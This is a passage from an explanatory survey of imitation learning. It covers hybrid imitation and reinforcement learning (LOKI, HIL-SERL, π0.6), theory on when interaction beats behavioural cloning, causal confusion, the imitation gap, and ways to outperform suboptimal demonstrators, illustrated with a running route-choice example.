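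Cheng and colleagues proved that LOKI then does almost as well as a learner that starts policy gradient training from the demonstrator's own policy. LOKI can therefore improve on a suboptimal demonstrator, though the theory guarantees only a local optimum. At the fork, the imitating learner would take A about 20% of the time, which is often enough for it to find out through reinforcement learning that A is better and come to take it every time.

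LOKI was tested on five simulated control tasks, with a partly trained policy as the demonstrator. On a two-legged walker, imitation alone matched the demonstrator in 15 rounds, whereas reinforcement learning had needed 100 rounds to train that policy, but imitation then stopped improving. LOKI learned as quickly at the start, kept improving after it switched to reinforcement learning, and ended level with a learner that had started from the demonstrator's policy.

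The experiments also included a fixed mixture that weighted imitation and reinforcement learning equally. It beat the demonstrator on the two simpler tasks but did worse than reinforcement learning alone on the three walking and hopping tasks. This is evidence against that mixture, but not against the hybrid reward in general. The mixture's imitation part relied on an estimate of the return the demonstrator would get from each state, and this estimate was unreliable in states the demonstrator had not visited. A discriminator that retrains on the learner's own behaviour doesn't need such an estimate.

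LOKI's imitation phase queries the demonstrator repeatedly, as DAgger does, so it works better with a program as the demonstrator than with a person. After LOKI switches to reinforcement learning, no imitation term keeps its policy close to the demonstrator's. If the task reward omits the school on route A, LOKI ends up taking A on every trip, while a hybrid learner with λ = 0.9 takes it on only 28% of trips. Keeping an imitation term throughout training reduces return somewhat when the task reward is right, but limits the damage when it is wrong.

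### Fading out the demonstrator

The influence of the demonstrations can also decline gradually. In *Learning Sparse Rewarded Tasks from Sub-Optimal Demonstrations* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020), half of the data used to train the policy initially comes from the demonstrations and half from the learner's own attempts. Once the learner produces episodes as good as the demonstrator's, the demonstrations' share falls towards zero.

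The method also changes what the learner imitates. Whenever one of the learner's attempts scores higher than the worst episode in the set of demonstrations, the method adds it to the set, and the discriminator then treats it as an example of good behaviour.

Suppose the mistaken driver records ten trips, 2 by A and 8 by B. The learner's trips by A score 10, so they join the set because they beat its worst score. Its trips by B only equal the worst score, so they are not added. After 30 additions, the set contains 32 trips by A and 8 by B, and a learner that matches it takes A 80% of the time. The task reward acts only as a filter, so multiplying all the scores by ten would change nothing, and there is no λ to adjust. However, when scores depend on luck, the filter can also admit reckless attempts that happen to succeed.

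Zhu, Lin and colleagues tested this on four simulated movement tasks in which the learner saw only a total score at the end of each episode. The learner surpassed its partly trained demonstrators with as few as one demonstration. With the same tasks and an otherwise identical method, but a fixed set of demonstrations, it improved only to the demonstrators' level. The gain over the demonstrators therefore came from changing what the learner imitated.

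A baseline with a fixed hybrid reward did poorly on the same tasks because a single delayed score per episode gave it too little information to learn from. A fixed hybrid worked well in the simulated arm experiments, where the task reward marked each stage. The best way to combine the two signals seems to depend on how often the task reward gives useful feedback.

### Real robots that practise after imitation

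Recent robot systems also start from demonstrations and improve by trial and error, but most don't use an adversarial imitation reward. *π*0.6*, from the company Physical Intelligence, starts with a large model trained on tens of thousands of hours of robot demonstrations. The robot then practises a particular task, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, a person takes control to correct a mistake.

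The reward is −1 for each step until the task succeeds, with a large penalty for failure, so faster successes score higher. A second network learns to predict this score. The system uses its predictions to estimate the advantage of each recorded action, then labels the action "positive" if the advantage exceeds a threshold and "negative" otherwise. The policy trains on all the actions, with the label as an extra input. When the robot runs, the system sets the label to "positive".

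At the fork, the mistaken driver's trips by A would get a positive label and the trips by B a negative one. A policy trained on both would take A every time when given the positive label. The method uses supervised learning, as behavioural cloning does, but the labels mark which recorded actions to prefer. It still needs some examples of A. *π*0.6* acknowledges that its exploration is limited and depends on random variation in the policy and on human corrections to find new solutions.

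Practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on espresso making and on folding varied laundry, compared with the same model after training on demonstrations of the task. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of practice without human corrections raised the hourly rate by 50%. In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time. These are large improvements over imitation, but the paper compares the results with earlier versions of the model and other training methods, not with people steering the same robots. Its stated goals include speed and robustness beyond human teleoperation, and the results don't show whether the robots achieved that.

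*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports even higher success rates for a system called HIL-SERL. A person first provides 20 to 30 demonstrations of a task. The robot then practises, and the person takes over briefly when it gets stuck. A classifier trained on images of success and failure supplies the task reward. Half of each training batch comes from demonstrations and corrections and half from the robot's practice, but the reward does not depend on resembling the human.

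The tasks included inserting a memory card into a motherboard, assembling furniture and fitting a timing belt with two arms. Most took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, and the final policies succeeded in every test trial. Imitation policies had an average success rate of 49.7%, although for most tasks they had the same number of practice episodes and a similar amount of human correction. The policies trained with a task reward were also faster, taking 5.4 seconds on average compared with 9.6 for the imitation policies. Luo and colleagues attribute the speed to the discounted task reward.

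They describe the speeds as "super-human", but they compare only the times of robot policies. Their figure of about 10 seconds per demonstration is an assumption for estimating how much data to collect. A person using a 3D mouse may well be slower than the robot at these tasks, but somebody would need to time the operators on the same tasks to establish that.

HIL-SERL also provides evidence on whether it is harmful to keep pulling the policy towards the demonstrations throughout training. The table gives success rates on three tasks for several methods. These include DAPG, which penalises actions that differ from the demonstrations, and IBRL, which chooses between the actions proposed by a cloned policy and a reinforcement learning policy.

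| Method | Memory card | Car dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 12% | 35% | 46% | 31% |
| DAPG | 8% | 18% | 72% | 33% |
| IBRL | 75% | 0% | 95% | 57% |
| HIL-SERL without corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% | 49% |
| HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HIL-SERL without demonstrations or corrections | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Luo and colleagues argue that DAPG stays close to cloning because it ties the policy to the demonstrations, and its average is almost the same as cloning's. But the comparison with HIL-SERL, the full system, is uneven, because on the first two tasks only HIL-SERL received corrections during practice. Without corrections, HIL-SERL's average falls to 49%, below IBRL's, so most of its lead on those tasks comes from the corrections. The last row supports the more basic claim that demonstrations solve exploration, since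 reinforcement learning without human data never succeeded.

Later systems continue in this direction. *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts with 20 successful demonstrations and uses human corrections to train a robot arm on five tasks, including precise assembly and handling soft objects, and compares the result with HIL-SERL and other learning methods. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes other variants, including ConRFT, which combines behavioural cloning with a learned estimate of each action's future reward. The paper criticises such systems for using reinforcement learning for the whole task instead of dividing it into stages, and for not explicitly addressing changes in what the cameras see.

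Scoring higher than a cloned policy does not show that any of these robots beats its operator, because a clone can be much worse than the person it copies. For example, the imitation policy for the timing belt succeeded in only 2% of trials, although people could demonstrate the task. *RL-100* includes a more useful comparison, with teleoperators.

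## Whether practice in the environment improves on offline copying

Supporters of behavioural cloning cite theory in which its error is close to the smallest that any method can guarantee. Supporters of inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial imitation reply that recordings of a good demonstrator never show a learner the consequences of its own mistakes, so it has to practise in the environment. Both sides have proofs and experiments, but the results conflict less than they seem to because they rest on different assumptions about the learner, the data and what the demonstrator can see.

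"Interaction" can also mean either only acting in the environment, as in adversarial imitation, or querying the demonstrator as well, as in DAgger. The second is much harder to scale, because a simulator can run millions of practice episodes but no person can label millions of states.

### What each method measures

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, classified imitation methods by the errors they can detect. They started from the shortfall, the demonstrator's expected return minus the learner's. There are several exact ways to write this number, some of which use the value of an action, meaning the return from taking that action now and following a given policy afterwards.

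- **Rewards:** compare the total reward in the demonstrator's episodes with the total in the learner's. The learner has to act in the environment to produce its episodes.
- **Values in recorded states:** in each state the demonstrator visited, compare the value of the demonstrator's action with the value of the learner's, assuming that the learner acts from then on. This needs only the recordings.
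- **Values in the learner's states:** in each state the learner reaches, compare the two actions, assuming that the demonstrator acts from then on. The learner has to act, and the demonstrator has to say what they would have done.

The learner knows neither the reward nor the values, so it guards against the worst case over a class of functions, as in Syed and Schapire's game. Swamy and colleagues call the averages of these functions "moments". Suppose training leaves an average error of ε per step, relative to the largest value a function in the class can take. The table shows the most return the learner can then lose, up to a constant factor. There, u is the most return that one wrong action can lose if the demonstrator takes over afterwards, as in the analysis of DAgger.

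| What the learner matches | Acts in the environment | Queries the demonstrator | Largest shortfall | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Yes | No | ε × horizon | GAIL |
| Values in recorded states | No | No | ε × horizon² | Behavioural cloning |
| Values in the learner's states | Yes | Yes | ε × u × horizon | DAgger |

An example of driving on a cliff road shows where the extra factor comes from. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and a car that goes over the edge loses 1 point at every step until the end. A learner drives off the edge at the first step in 10% of episodes and otherwise copies the demonstrator perfectly. On the recorded states, its error rate is 0.1 at the first step and 0 at the other 99, which averages to 0.001. But it loses about 10 points per episode, which is 0.001 × 100².

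A reward-matching method compares whole episodes, and this learner spends 10% of its time at the bottom of the cliff, so its average error is about 0.1. To reach an error of 0.001, it could go over the edge in only 0.1% of episodes, and it would then lose about 0.1 points. Reward matching has the better guarantee because a given ε is much harder to reach.

Querying the demonstrator doesn't help on this road, where u is as large as the horizon. Swamy and colleagues also proved that in some problems of this kind, a fixed rate of wrong actions causes a loss that grows with the square of the horizon, however the learner was trained. To keep the loss proportional to the horizon, the learner has to make fewer mistakes per step as episodes get longer. The learner can discover this through practice, but practice doesn't make mistakes easier to recover from.

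### Why cloning can still be optimal

This analysis takes ε as given. Foster, Block and Misra instead take the number of recordings as given. Under their assumptions, enough recordings would rule out the clone in the cliff example.

The two analyses differ most in the sources of error they allow. Swamy and colleagues list a restricted policy class, imperfect optimisation and estimation from too few demonstrations, and more demonstrations reduce only the last of these. Foster and colleagues assume that the policy class contains the demonstrator's policy and that training finds the best fit, which removes the other two sources. If either assumption fails, some error remains however much data the learner has, and it then matters whether the method lets the learner observe the consequences of its errors.

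Practice in the environment is most useful when demonstrations are scarce or when disturbances push the learner into unfamiliar states. Swamy and colleagues found that cloning recovered the best policy on two simulated walking robots once it had enough data, but on one of them, HalfCheetah, their reward-matching method learned a strong policy from far fewer demonstrations. In later experiments for *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) expected simple cloning to match the demonstrator with 64 demonstrations per task, so they made the tasks harder by replacing some of the policy's actions with random ones.

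### When the learner is too small to copy the demonstrator

A demonstrator's choices can be more complicated than the task requires. For example, a driver might choose between two equally fast lanes according to the colour of the car in front. A clone has to recognise colours to copy this, but a learner that only has to match the driver's return needs to learn only that the lanes are equally good.

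Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, asked when a learner can take advantage of this. Their method, OVI, works through the episode one step at a time:

1. Run the policy already learned for the earlier steps, and ask the demonstrator for an action in each state it reaches.
2. Search a class of value functions for the one under which the demonstrator's actions most outscore the learner's.
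3. Make the actions that this function rates highly more probable, and repeat the search.
4. Average the resulting policies and move on to the next step.

OVI works if the class the learner searches contains the demonstrator's value function, even when the learner cannot represent the demonstrator's policy. The table shows when efficient learning is possible in the worst case for tasks with more than one step. Learning is efficient if the amount of data required depends on the size of the class, not on the number of states.

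| What the learner can represent | Recordings alone | Acting and querying |
|---|---|---|
| The reward | No | No |
| The demonstrator's value function | No | Yes |
| The demonstrator's policy | Yes | Yes |

The middle row is the clearest theoretical case for querying the demonstrator. A learner that does not copy the demonstrator's actions ends up in states outside the recordings. Viano and colleagues constructed problems with only two candidate value functions in which every offline method still needs data proportional to the number of states, while OVI succeeds with a single query outside the recorded states.

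The top row shows a possible problem for inverse reinforcement learning. Knowing which states are rewarding doesn't tell the learner which actions lead to them. It has to learn that by acting or by copying, in the worst case separately for each state.

On four small control tasks, the demonstrator was a trained network with two layers of 64 units, and the learners had between 2 and 64 units per layer. Offline methods received 10 recorded episodes, and interactive methods received 10 rounds of labels. With 64 units per layer, cloning and DAgger both did well on all four tasks. The returns of both fell as the network shrank, while OVI still performed well with 2 units per layer. DAgger also queries the demonstrator, so queries alone did not explain the difference. In a separate artificial task, OVI matched the demonstrator's return much faster than DAgger did, but its behaviour did not become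 any more like the demonstrator's.

OVI needs a demonstrator who can answer many queries. The number of queries in its main guarantee grows with the fifth power of the horizon, considerably faster than the amount of data that cloning needs when the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy. So many queries are easier to accept when a large network teaches a small one than when a person teaches a robot.

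### Making practice cheaper

Even without queries, practice can take a lot of computation. If a task has three possible actions at each of 20 steps, and every sequence of actions leads somewhere different, a reward-matching learner may have to search 3^20 sequences, or about 3.5 billion. A learner that copies the demonstrator's choice at each recorded step considers only 3 × 20, or 60, options. Swamy and colleagues describe this search as a hidden drawback of matching rewards.

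Ren and colleagues argue that much of it is unnecessary. Standard inverse reinforcement learning looks for the best possible policy under each reward that the adversary chooses. This policy may behave nothing like the demonstrator, and the next reward may send the search somewhere else entirely. But the learner only has to do as well as the demonstrator. Ren and colleagues proved that

shortfall ≤ average amount by which the learner trails the demonstrator under the chosen rewards + a term that vanishes with more rounds.

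The bound doesn't mention the best policy, so any training method that keeps up with the demonstrator on average is good enough.

HyPE mixes demonstration data with the learner's own attempts when it trains the value network. The demonstrations show where the reward is, so the learner doesn't have to find it by chance. HIL-SERL uses the same kind of mixture with a task reward, whereas HyPE trains only on the adversary's reward and still aims to match the demonstrator. A second method, HyPER, also learns a model of the environment and can start practising in it from any recorded state, which a physical robot usually can't do.

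On simulated walking tasks with random disturbances, HyPE and HyPER both reached the demonstrator's level with much less practice than the alternatives. HyPER used 150,000 steps of real interaction, compared with 1 million for the methods without a model. Results were more mixed in a large maze that a four-legged robot had to cross. The interactive comparison methods all scored zero there, while cloning made some progress, so practice that ignores the demonstrator's actions can be worse than no practice when exploration is hard. HyPE scored above zero but below cloning, and overtook it only when the simulator could reset the robot to recorded states. HyPER beat cloning without these resets.

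Engineers have often tried to shortcut adversarial imitation by starting from a cloned policy, and have usually found that the policy gets worse as soon as adversarial training begins. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*. Their bound on the learner's shortfall relative to the demonstrator includes one term for how far the starting policy is from the demonstrator's and another for how inaccurately the starting reward measures the gap between the two policies. Cloning reduces the first term, but the discriminator still starts with random weights, so its early rewards can make a good policy worse.

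Their remedy takes the starting reward from the clone as well:

starting reward for action a in state s = ln π(a | s), where π is the cloned policy.

At the fork, using the log-probabilities of a clone of the noisy demonstrator as rewards gives ln 0.7 for route A and ln 0.3 for route B. The gap is 0.85, the same as in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. On longer tasks, if the clone is accurate and the demonstrator chooses actions with the probabilities that the maximum-entropy model assumes, the log-probability at each step equals the true reward plus the expected change in a score attached to the state. Over an episode, these changes cancel out except for a constant that depends on the starting state, so the clone's log-probabilities rank policies the same way as the true reward.

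Xu and colleagues proved their result for tasks with finitely many states and actions. In an earlier bound for adversarial imitation without pretraining, some of the error shrinks only with more practice. In the new bound, every term that depends on practice also shrinks with more demonstrations. Those terms stay the same size if there are four times as many demonstrations and a quarter as many practice rounds.

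The new bound also contains a factor C, the largest ratio between how often the clone visits a state and how often the demonstrator does. If the clone drives onto the verge once in ten trips and the demonstrator once in a million, C is at least 100,000. The guarantee is therefore weakest for clones that leave the demonstrator's path, and these clones most need practice.

The method learned at least as fast as earlier adversarial methods on all eight simulated control tasks tested, with trained policies as demonstrators. Starting from a cloned policy alone gave little advantage over starting from scratch, as the theory predicts. The results are encouraging, but each comes from only three training runs.

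Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, study how much data adversarial imitation needs when it includes penalties like those in GAIL. One penalty discourages large rewards, and another keeps the policy close to a reference policy. They prove that with N demonstrations and K practice episodes, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/N + 1/K, even if the demonstrator acts randomly. Earlier general bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√N + 1/√K. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes about 100 demonstrations and 100 practice episodes under the new bound, and about 10,000 of each under the old ones.

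The two bounds apply to different errors, however. The new one is for the penalised objective, and the policy that minimises that objective may have a lower return than the demonstrator. Weakening the policy penalty would reduce this bias, but the bound on the amount of practice is inversely proportional to the penalty's weight. If the weight has to shrink in proportion to the target error, the bound rises back to about 10,000 episodes. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not give the same rate for ordinary imitation. They also reject the claim that practice is always necessary, because cloning already achieves the 1/N rate for deterministic demonstrators without practice.

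### Small errors in continuous control

The argument that cloning can work without practice assumes that the learner usually chooses exactly the same action as the demonstrator. This is reasonable when the learner chooses between two routes or picks a word from a list. But when actions are continuous, as with a steering angle, the learner almost never matches the demonstrator exactly, so it drifts slightly from the demonstrator's path at every step.

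Suppose a robot arm's distance from the intended path shrinks by 10% per step if nobody corrects it. The demonstrator always stays on the path, so the recordings don't show how to respond to a deviation. A cloned policy might push the arm further out each step by 20% of its current distance. The distance then grows by a net 10% per step, and an error of 0.001 millimetres becomes about 14 millimetres after 100 steps. The clone has made a stable system unstable, even though its actions on the recorded path are almost perfect.

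In this example, a cautious learner could avoid the problem by not responding to deviations. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* proves that such a solution doesn't always exist. In some families of problems, the environment and the demonstrator are both smooth, deterministic and stable, yet the learner's error in execution exceeds its error on the demonstrator's states by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. This holds for any algorithm whose policies have smoothly varying average actions and a simple form of randomness. More flexible policies that can represent several distinct choices may avoid exponential growth in these problems, but if they do, they learn more slowly from data. When actions are discrete, the error grows at most polynomially with the horizon.

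The paper proves that if the environment can be unstable, no offline method can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case. Avoiding it requires interaction, because the learner has to see what happens after it drifts. Adversarial imitation and DAgger both include interaction, but the theorem does not show that either is enough in every unstable system.

### When the learner relies on the wrong clue

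Some failures of cloning come from the information in the recordings. Suppose a driver switches between the brake and the accelerator twice in every 100 steps, and the learner's input includes the pedal the driver was pressing at the previous step. A policy that repeats the last action matches the driver on 98% of steps, but if the car starts with the brake pressed, it never moves.

Researchers call this causal confusion, because the policy relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action instead of what causes it. If the traffic light is visible, a policy that uses it will predict the driver's actions better than one that repeats the last action, and the learner may find that better policy with enough data. If the light is outside the camera's view, repeating the last action may be the best available prediction, and more recordings of the same kind will only reinforce it. *Sequence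 Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) studies a closely related problem, the "latching effect", in which a policy keeps repeating its own past actions.

Practice can expose the shortcut. A car that never moves visits very different states from those in the recordings, so a discriminator can easily distinguish it from the demonstrator. In DAgger, the driver would tell the stationary car to accelerate when the light turned green. But if the learner can't see the light, it can't learn when to go from either kind of practice. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* notes that moment matching does not apply directly in such cases, because the functions to be matched depend on information the learner doesn't have.

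### The imitation gap

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) examines demonstrators that always have more information than the learner. This is common in simulation, where a route-planning program with a complete map may teach a robot that sees only what is in front of it. The paper proves that a learner that imitates such a demonstrator perfectly averages the demonstrator's actions over all the possibilities for what the learner can't see.

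For example, suppose a learner starts in the middle of a corridor, 10 steps from each end, and can see one step ahead. The goal is at one end, chosen at random. The demonstrator knows which end and walks straight there in 10 steps. The recordings go left half the time and right half the time, so the clone chooses a direction at random at every step until it can see an end. It takes about 91 steps on average. A learner that picked one direction, walked until it could see that end and turned back if necessary would average 19 steps. More recordings would bring the clone's choices closer to 50:50.

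Asking the demonstrator again what to do in the middle of the corridor gives the same mixture of answers. Adversarial imitation is more likely to help, because a learner that wanders for 80 steps is easy to distinguish from a demonstrator who goes straight to the goal. The learner could therefore learn to commit to a direction, even though it can't learn in advance which one is right.

That works only when the learner can find the missing information by acting, which it can't do in Weihs and colleagues' Poisoned Doors task. One door needs a long code and gives a reward of 1. The other doors are unlocked. One of them, which changes from episode to episode, gives a reward of 2, and the rest give −2. The demonstrator knows which door is good and always opens it. With three unlocked doors, a learner that imitates the demonstrator chooses among them at random, for an average return of −0.67. The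 best policy for a learner without the demonstrator's knowledge is to enter the code, which the demonstrator never needs to do.

No amount of matching leads to the code, so the learner needs the task reward. Their method, ADVISOR, combines imitation and reinforcement learning with a weight that depends on the state:

weight on imitation = e^(−αd).

Here α is a positive setting, and d measures how far the demonstrator's action probabilities are from those of an auxiliary policy trained only by imitation. If the auxiliary policy can predict the demonstrator, d is close to 0 and the learner imitates. At the three unlocked doors, the auxiliary policy gives each door a probability of 1/3, while the demonstrator gives one door a probability of 1, so d is ln 3. With α = 5, the weight on imitation is 1/243, and the learner relies almost entirely on the task reward. A fixed hybrid reward can't adjust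 the balance this way, because it uses the same λ in every state.

The table compares ADVISOR with other methods on Poisoned Doors and on two navigation tasks in realistic 3D buildings. In one navigation task, the robot has to reach a given position, and in the other, it has to find a given type of object.

| Training | Poisoned Doors, average reward | Reaching a position, success | Finding an object, success |
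|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 0 | 79.0% | 31.6% |
| Imitation only | −0.59 | 76.7% | 13.6% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning combined | −0.17 | 78.2% | 19.8% |
| ADVISOR | 1 | 88.2% | 29.9% |

On Poisoned Doors, the imitation group included DAgger, which queries the demonstrator during practice, so those queries did not solve the problem. A separate group that learned from recorded demonstrations, including GAIL, averaged −0.09. Only ADVISOR earned the full reward available to a learner without the demonstrator's knowledge. On object finding, the success rate with imitation was less than half that of reinforcement learning alone, and ADVISOR recovered most of the loss. After a tenth of the training, ADVISOR succeeded in 22.7% of attempts, compared with 11.1% for reinforcement learning alone.

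In another experiment, Weihs and colleagues varied how far the demonstrator and the learner could see in a two-dimensional version of the corridor. Cloned learners did almost as well as possible when the demonstrator had the same view as they did, but much worse when it could see even slightly further. Most of these demonstrators were programs whose view the researchers could control. When the demonstrator is a human driver who hears a siren or remembers yesterday's roadworks, researchers may not know what the recordings leave out.

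## Whether demonstrations alone can yield a better policy

A learner trained on a hybrid reward uses the task reward to outperform the demonstrator. Without a task reward, it can't tell from recordings alone which departures from the demonstrator would be improvements. At the fork, a learner that always takes the driver's more common route does better than the noisy driver, who usually takes the better route, but worse than the mistaken driver, who usually takes the worse one.

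To outperform its demonstrators, a learner with no task reward therefore needs either an assumption about how they go wrong or information besides their actions. Syed and Schapire's game, for example, uses the designer's knowledge of which features are good. The methods below rely on other assumptions.

### Sharpening a cloned policy

The simplest assumption is that the demonstrator's most common action is the best one. A clone can then improve by exaggerating the demonstrator's preferences. The usual way to do this is to lower the sampling temperature T, which changes the policy's probabilities to

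sharpened probability of a, proportional to π(a | s)^(1/T).

At T = 1 the policy is unchanged, and as T approaches 0 it comes closer to always taking its most probable action. Setting T = 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. For the clone of the noisy driver at the fork, 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.49 and 0.09, or about 84:16 after rescaling, and the return rises from 8.8 to about 9.4. The table also gives the returns for a clone of the mistaken driver and for a clone trained on equal numbers of trips from both drivers.

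| Temperature | Clone of the noisy driver | Clone of the mistaken driver | Clone of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| 0.5 | 9.4 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| 0.25 | 9.9 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| Near 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

The pooled drivers take route A on only 45% of trips, so sharpening makes their clone worse than either of them.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies when sharpening lets a model beat every demonstrator in its training data. In its theory, each example comes from one of several demonstrators, chosen uniformly at random. A perfect clone at temperature 1 then averages their action probabilities, so its expected reward is the average of theirs and can't exceed the best demonstrator's. The paper proves that the clone beats the best demonstrator at a low enough temperature if and only if it would do so by always taking its most probable action. This happens, for example,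 if a single demonstrator acts optimally apart from uniformly random slips. It also happens if several demonstrators are each perfect in different situations and random elsewhere, provided the test covers at least two of their specialities.

Pooling can help even when every demonstrator is usually wrong. Suppose two drivers reach a junction with three exits, and each takes the correct exit 40% of the time. When they are wrong, the first driver always goes left and the second always goes right. The pooled shares are 40% for the correct exit and 30% for each of the others, so a clone sharpened to pick the most common action is always correct. If both drivers made the same mistake, the wrong exit would have 60% and the sharpened clone would always take it. Zhang and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote, which cancels errors only if the voters make different ones.

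### Chess players with capped ratings

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained networks to predict the next character in records of human chess games from the website Lichess. The records included the moves and results, but not the players' ratings, the rules or a picture of the board. Each network learned only from games by players rated below a cap of 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The researchers then estimated each network's rating from 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish.

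At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1,000 and 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. The network capped at 1,500 did not exceed its cap. The first two results are clear cases of a learner beating all its human demonstrators without a task reward in training.

Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. For the network capped at 1,000, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. This fits the idea that weak players often choose reasonable moves but lose games through occasional blunders, and that different players make different ones.

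Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 1,500 to a lack of diversity. They argue that a player rated 1,000 resembles a player rated 1,500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1,500 does not resemble a player rated 2,000 who does the same. As the cap rose, players' moves in the same position became less varied on average, but the researchers could measure this only in common positions, which excludes most of the middle of the game. It is also possible that a network of this size, without the board position as input, can't get far beyond 1,500 whatever data it is trained on. A separate simulation with artificial data supports the role of diversity more directly, since the model beat the best demonstrator at low temperatures when the demonstrators' errors varied widely.

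The researchers describe the effect as "just denoising of errors" and do not claim that it produces solutions a human expert could not devise. A sharpened clone chooses more consistently among moves that people already make. Removing all the randomness can cause problems in other tasks, and Brown and colleagues found that deterministic clones often got stuck in Atari games. In *Breakout*, such a clone may lose a ball and never launch another.

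### Working out who is good at what

Sharpening weights every demonstrator equally, whereas ILEED, the method of Beliaev and colleagues, estimates how much to trust each demonstrator in each state. ILEED requires recordings labelled by demonstrator, but not ratings of the demonstrators' skill.

ILEED assumes that all the demonstrators follow the same optimal policy π*, mixed with random actions. For a choice among K actions, demonstrator i's policy is

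πᵢ(a | s) = ρᵢ(s) · π*(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s))/K,

where the expertise ρᵢ(s) lies between 0 and 1. A demonstrator with expertise 1 acts optimally, and one with expertise 0 acts at random. The method represents each state by a list of the skills it requires and each demonstrator by a list of their abilities. It multiplies the matching entries, adds them up and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the policy, the skills and the abilities together to minimise the log loss on the recorded actions. For continuous actions, lower expertise means a wider spread around the optimal actions.

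If the optimal policy always takes route A, the noisy driver's 70:30 split corresponds to an expertise of 0.4, since 0.4 + 0.6/2 = 0.7. But an expertise of 1 fits equally well if the optimal policy takes A 70% of the time. Data from one state can't show which explanation is right. Beliaev and colleagues prove that their method can recover the optimal policy if it is given the skills each state requires and states share skills in a way that rules out the alternative explanations. The proof also assumes that the demonstrators err at random.

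The two drivers show what can happen when that assumption fails. If ILEED models A as the better route, it can't fit the mistaken driver, who chooses A only 20% of the time, because random mistakes would never push that share below 50%. The closest fit treats that driver as completely random, which gives an average log loss of 0.65 over equal numbers of trips from both drivers. If ILEED models B as the better route, it can fit the mistaken driver exactly and treat the noisy driver as random, for a loss of 0.60. The loss is lower with B, so ILEED would favour the mistaken driver, who is more consistent.

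When mistakes are random, ILEED can identify good demonstrators even when there are very few. In a simulated grid with moving obstacles, one of ten demonstrators almost always followed a trained policy and the other nine acted almost entirely at random. ILEED scored 0.91 out of 1, compared with 0.18 for behavioural cloning. Beliaev and colleagues report that ILEED outperformed competing methods in 21 of their 23 experimental settings, by 7% on average and by up to 60%.

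Those wins are over other learning methods, and the direct comparison with demonstrators comes from a simulation of three grid tasks in a row. Each of three demonstrators always followed a trained policy on one task, but on the other two followed it only some of the time and otherwise acted at random.

| How often demonstrators acted well outside their speciality | Average demonstrator | Best demonstrator | ILEED |
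|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

ILEED beat the best demonstrator by a wide margin when each demonstrator was good at something different. When all the demonstrators were competent, there was little to combine, and the learner's own errors made it do worse than the best demonstrator. The first result came from the only experiment that let a demonstrator's expertise vary by state. In the others, Beliaev and colleagues gave each demonstrator a single level of expertise because the extra detail did not help.

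The human data supports a more modest claim, that ILEED can outperform behavioural cloning. Six people of varying skill steered a robot arm to place a square nut on a rod. Averaged over seven combinations of their recordings, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the strongest cloning method. The experiment did not compare ILEED with the operators. In chess endgames, ILEED received games from five groups of players without their ratings, and its estimates of expertise ranked the groups correctly, although the top two were almost tied, at 0.9328 and 0.9329.

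### Scores for the quality of demonstrations

People can also say directly which parts of the recordings are good. In *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) assume that some of the recordings come from an optimal policy, and that a labeller gives some state-action pairs a confidence score r, the probability that the pair came from that policy. If a share α of all the pairs came from that policy, weighting each pair by r/α turns the mixed recordings into a sample of optimal behaviour.

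Suppose half the trips come from a better driver who always takes A, and half from the mistaken driver. Then 60% of all trips use A. Five in six of those trips come from the better driver, and none of the trips that use B do, so r is 0.83 for A and 0 for B. With α = 0.5, the weighted share of A is 0.6 × 0.83/0.5 = 1. A learner that matches the weighted recordings always takes A.

Wu and colleagues built two versions of GAIL on this idea. One trains a classifier to estimate the missing scores and uses the scores to weight all the recordings. The other blends the learner's behaviour with the suboptimal part of the recordings and compares this blend with the full set, so the two match only if the learner acts optimally. In simulated control tasks, a third of the data came from a fully trained policy and the rest from two partly trained ones. With scores for 20% of the pairs, the second version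 came close to the optimal policy in four tasks, though both versions gained less on the Walker2d robot.

A learner that succeeds in this way beats the average of its demonstrators, but its target is the best policy already in the mixture. The scores also add information that the demonstrations do not contain. In the experiments, a trained classifier provided the scores in place of a human labeller.

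### Learning a reward from rankings

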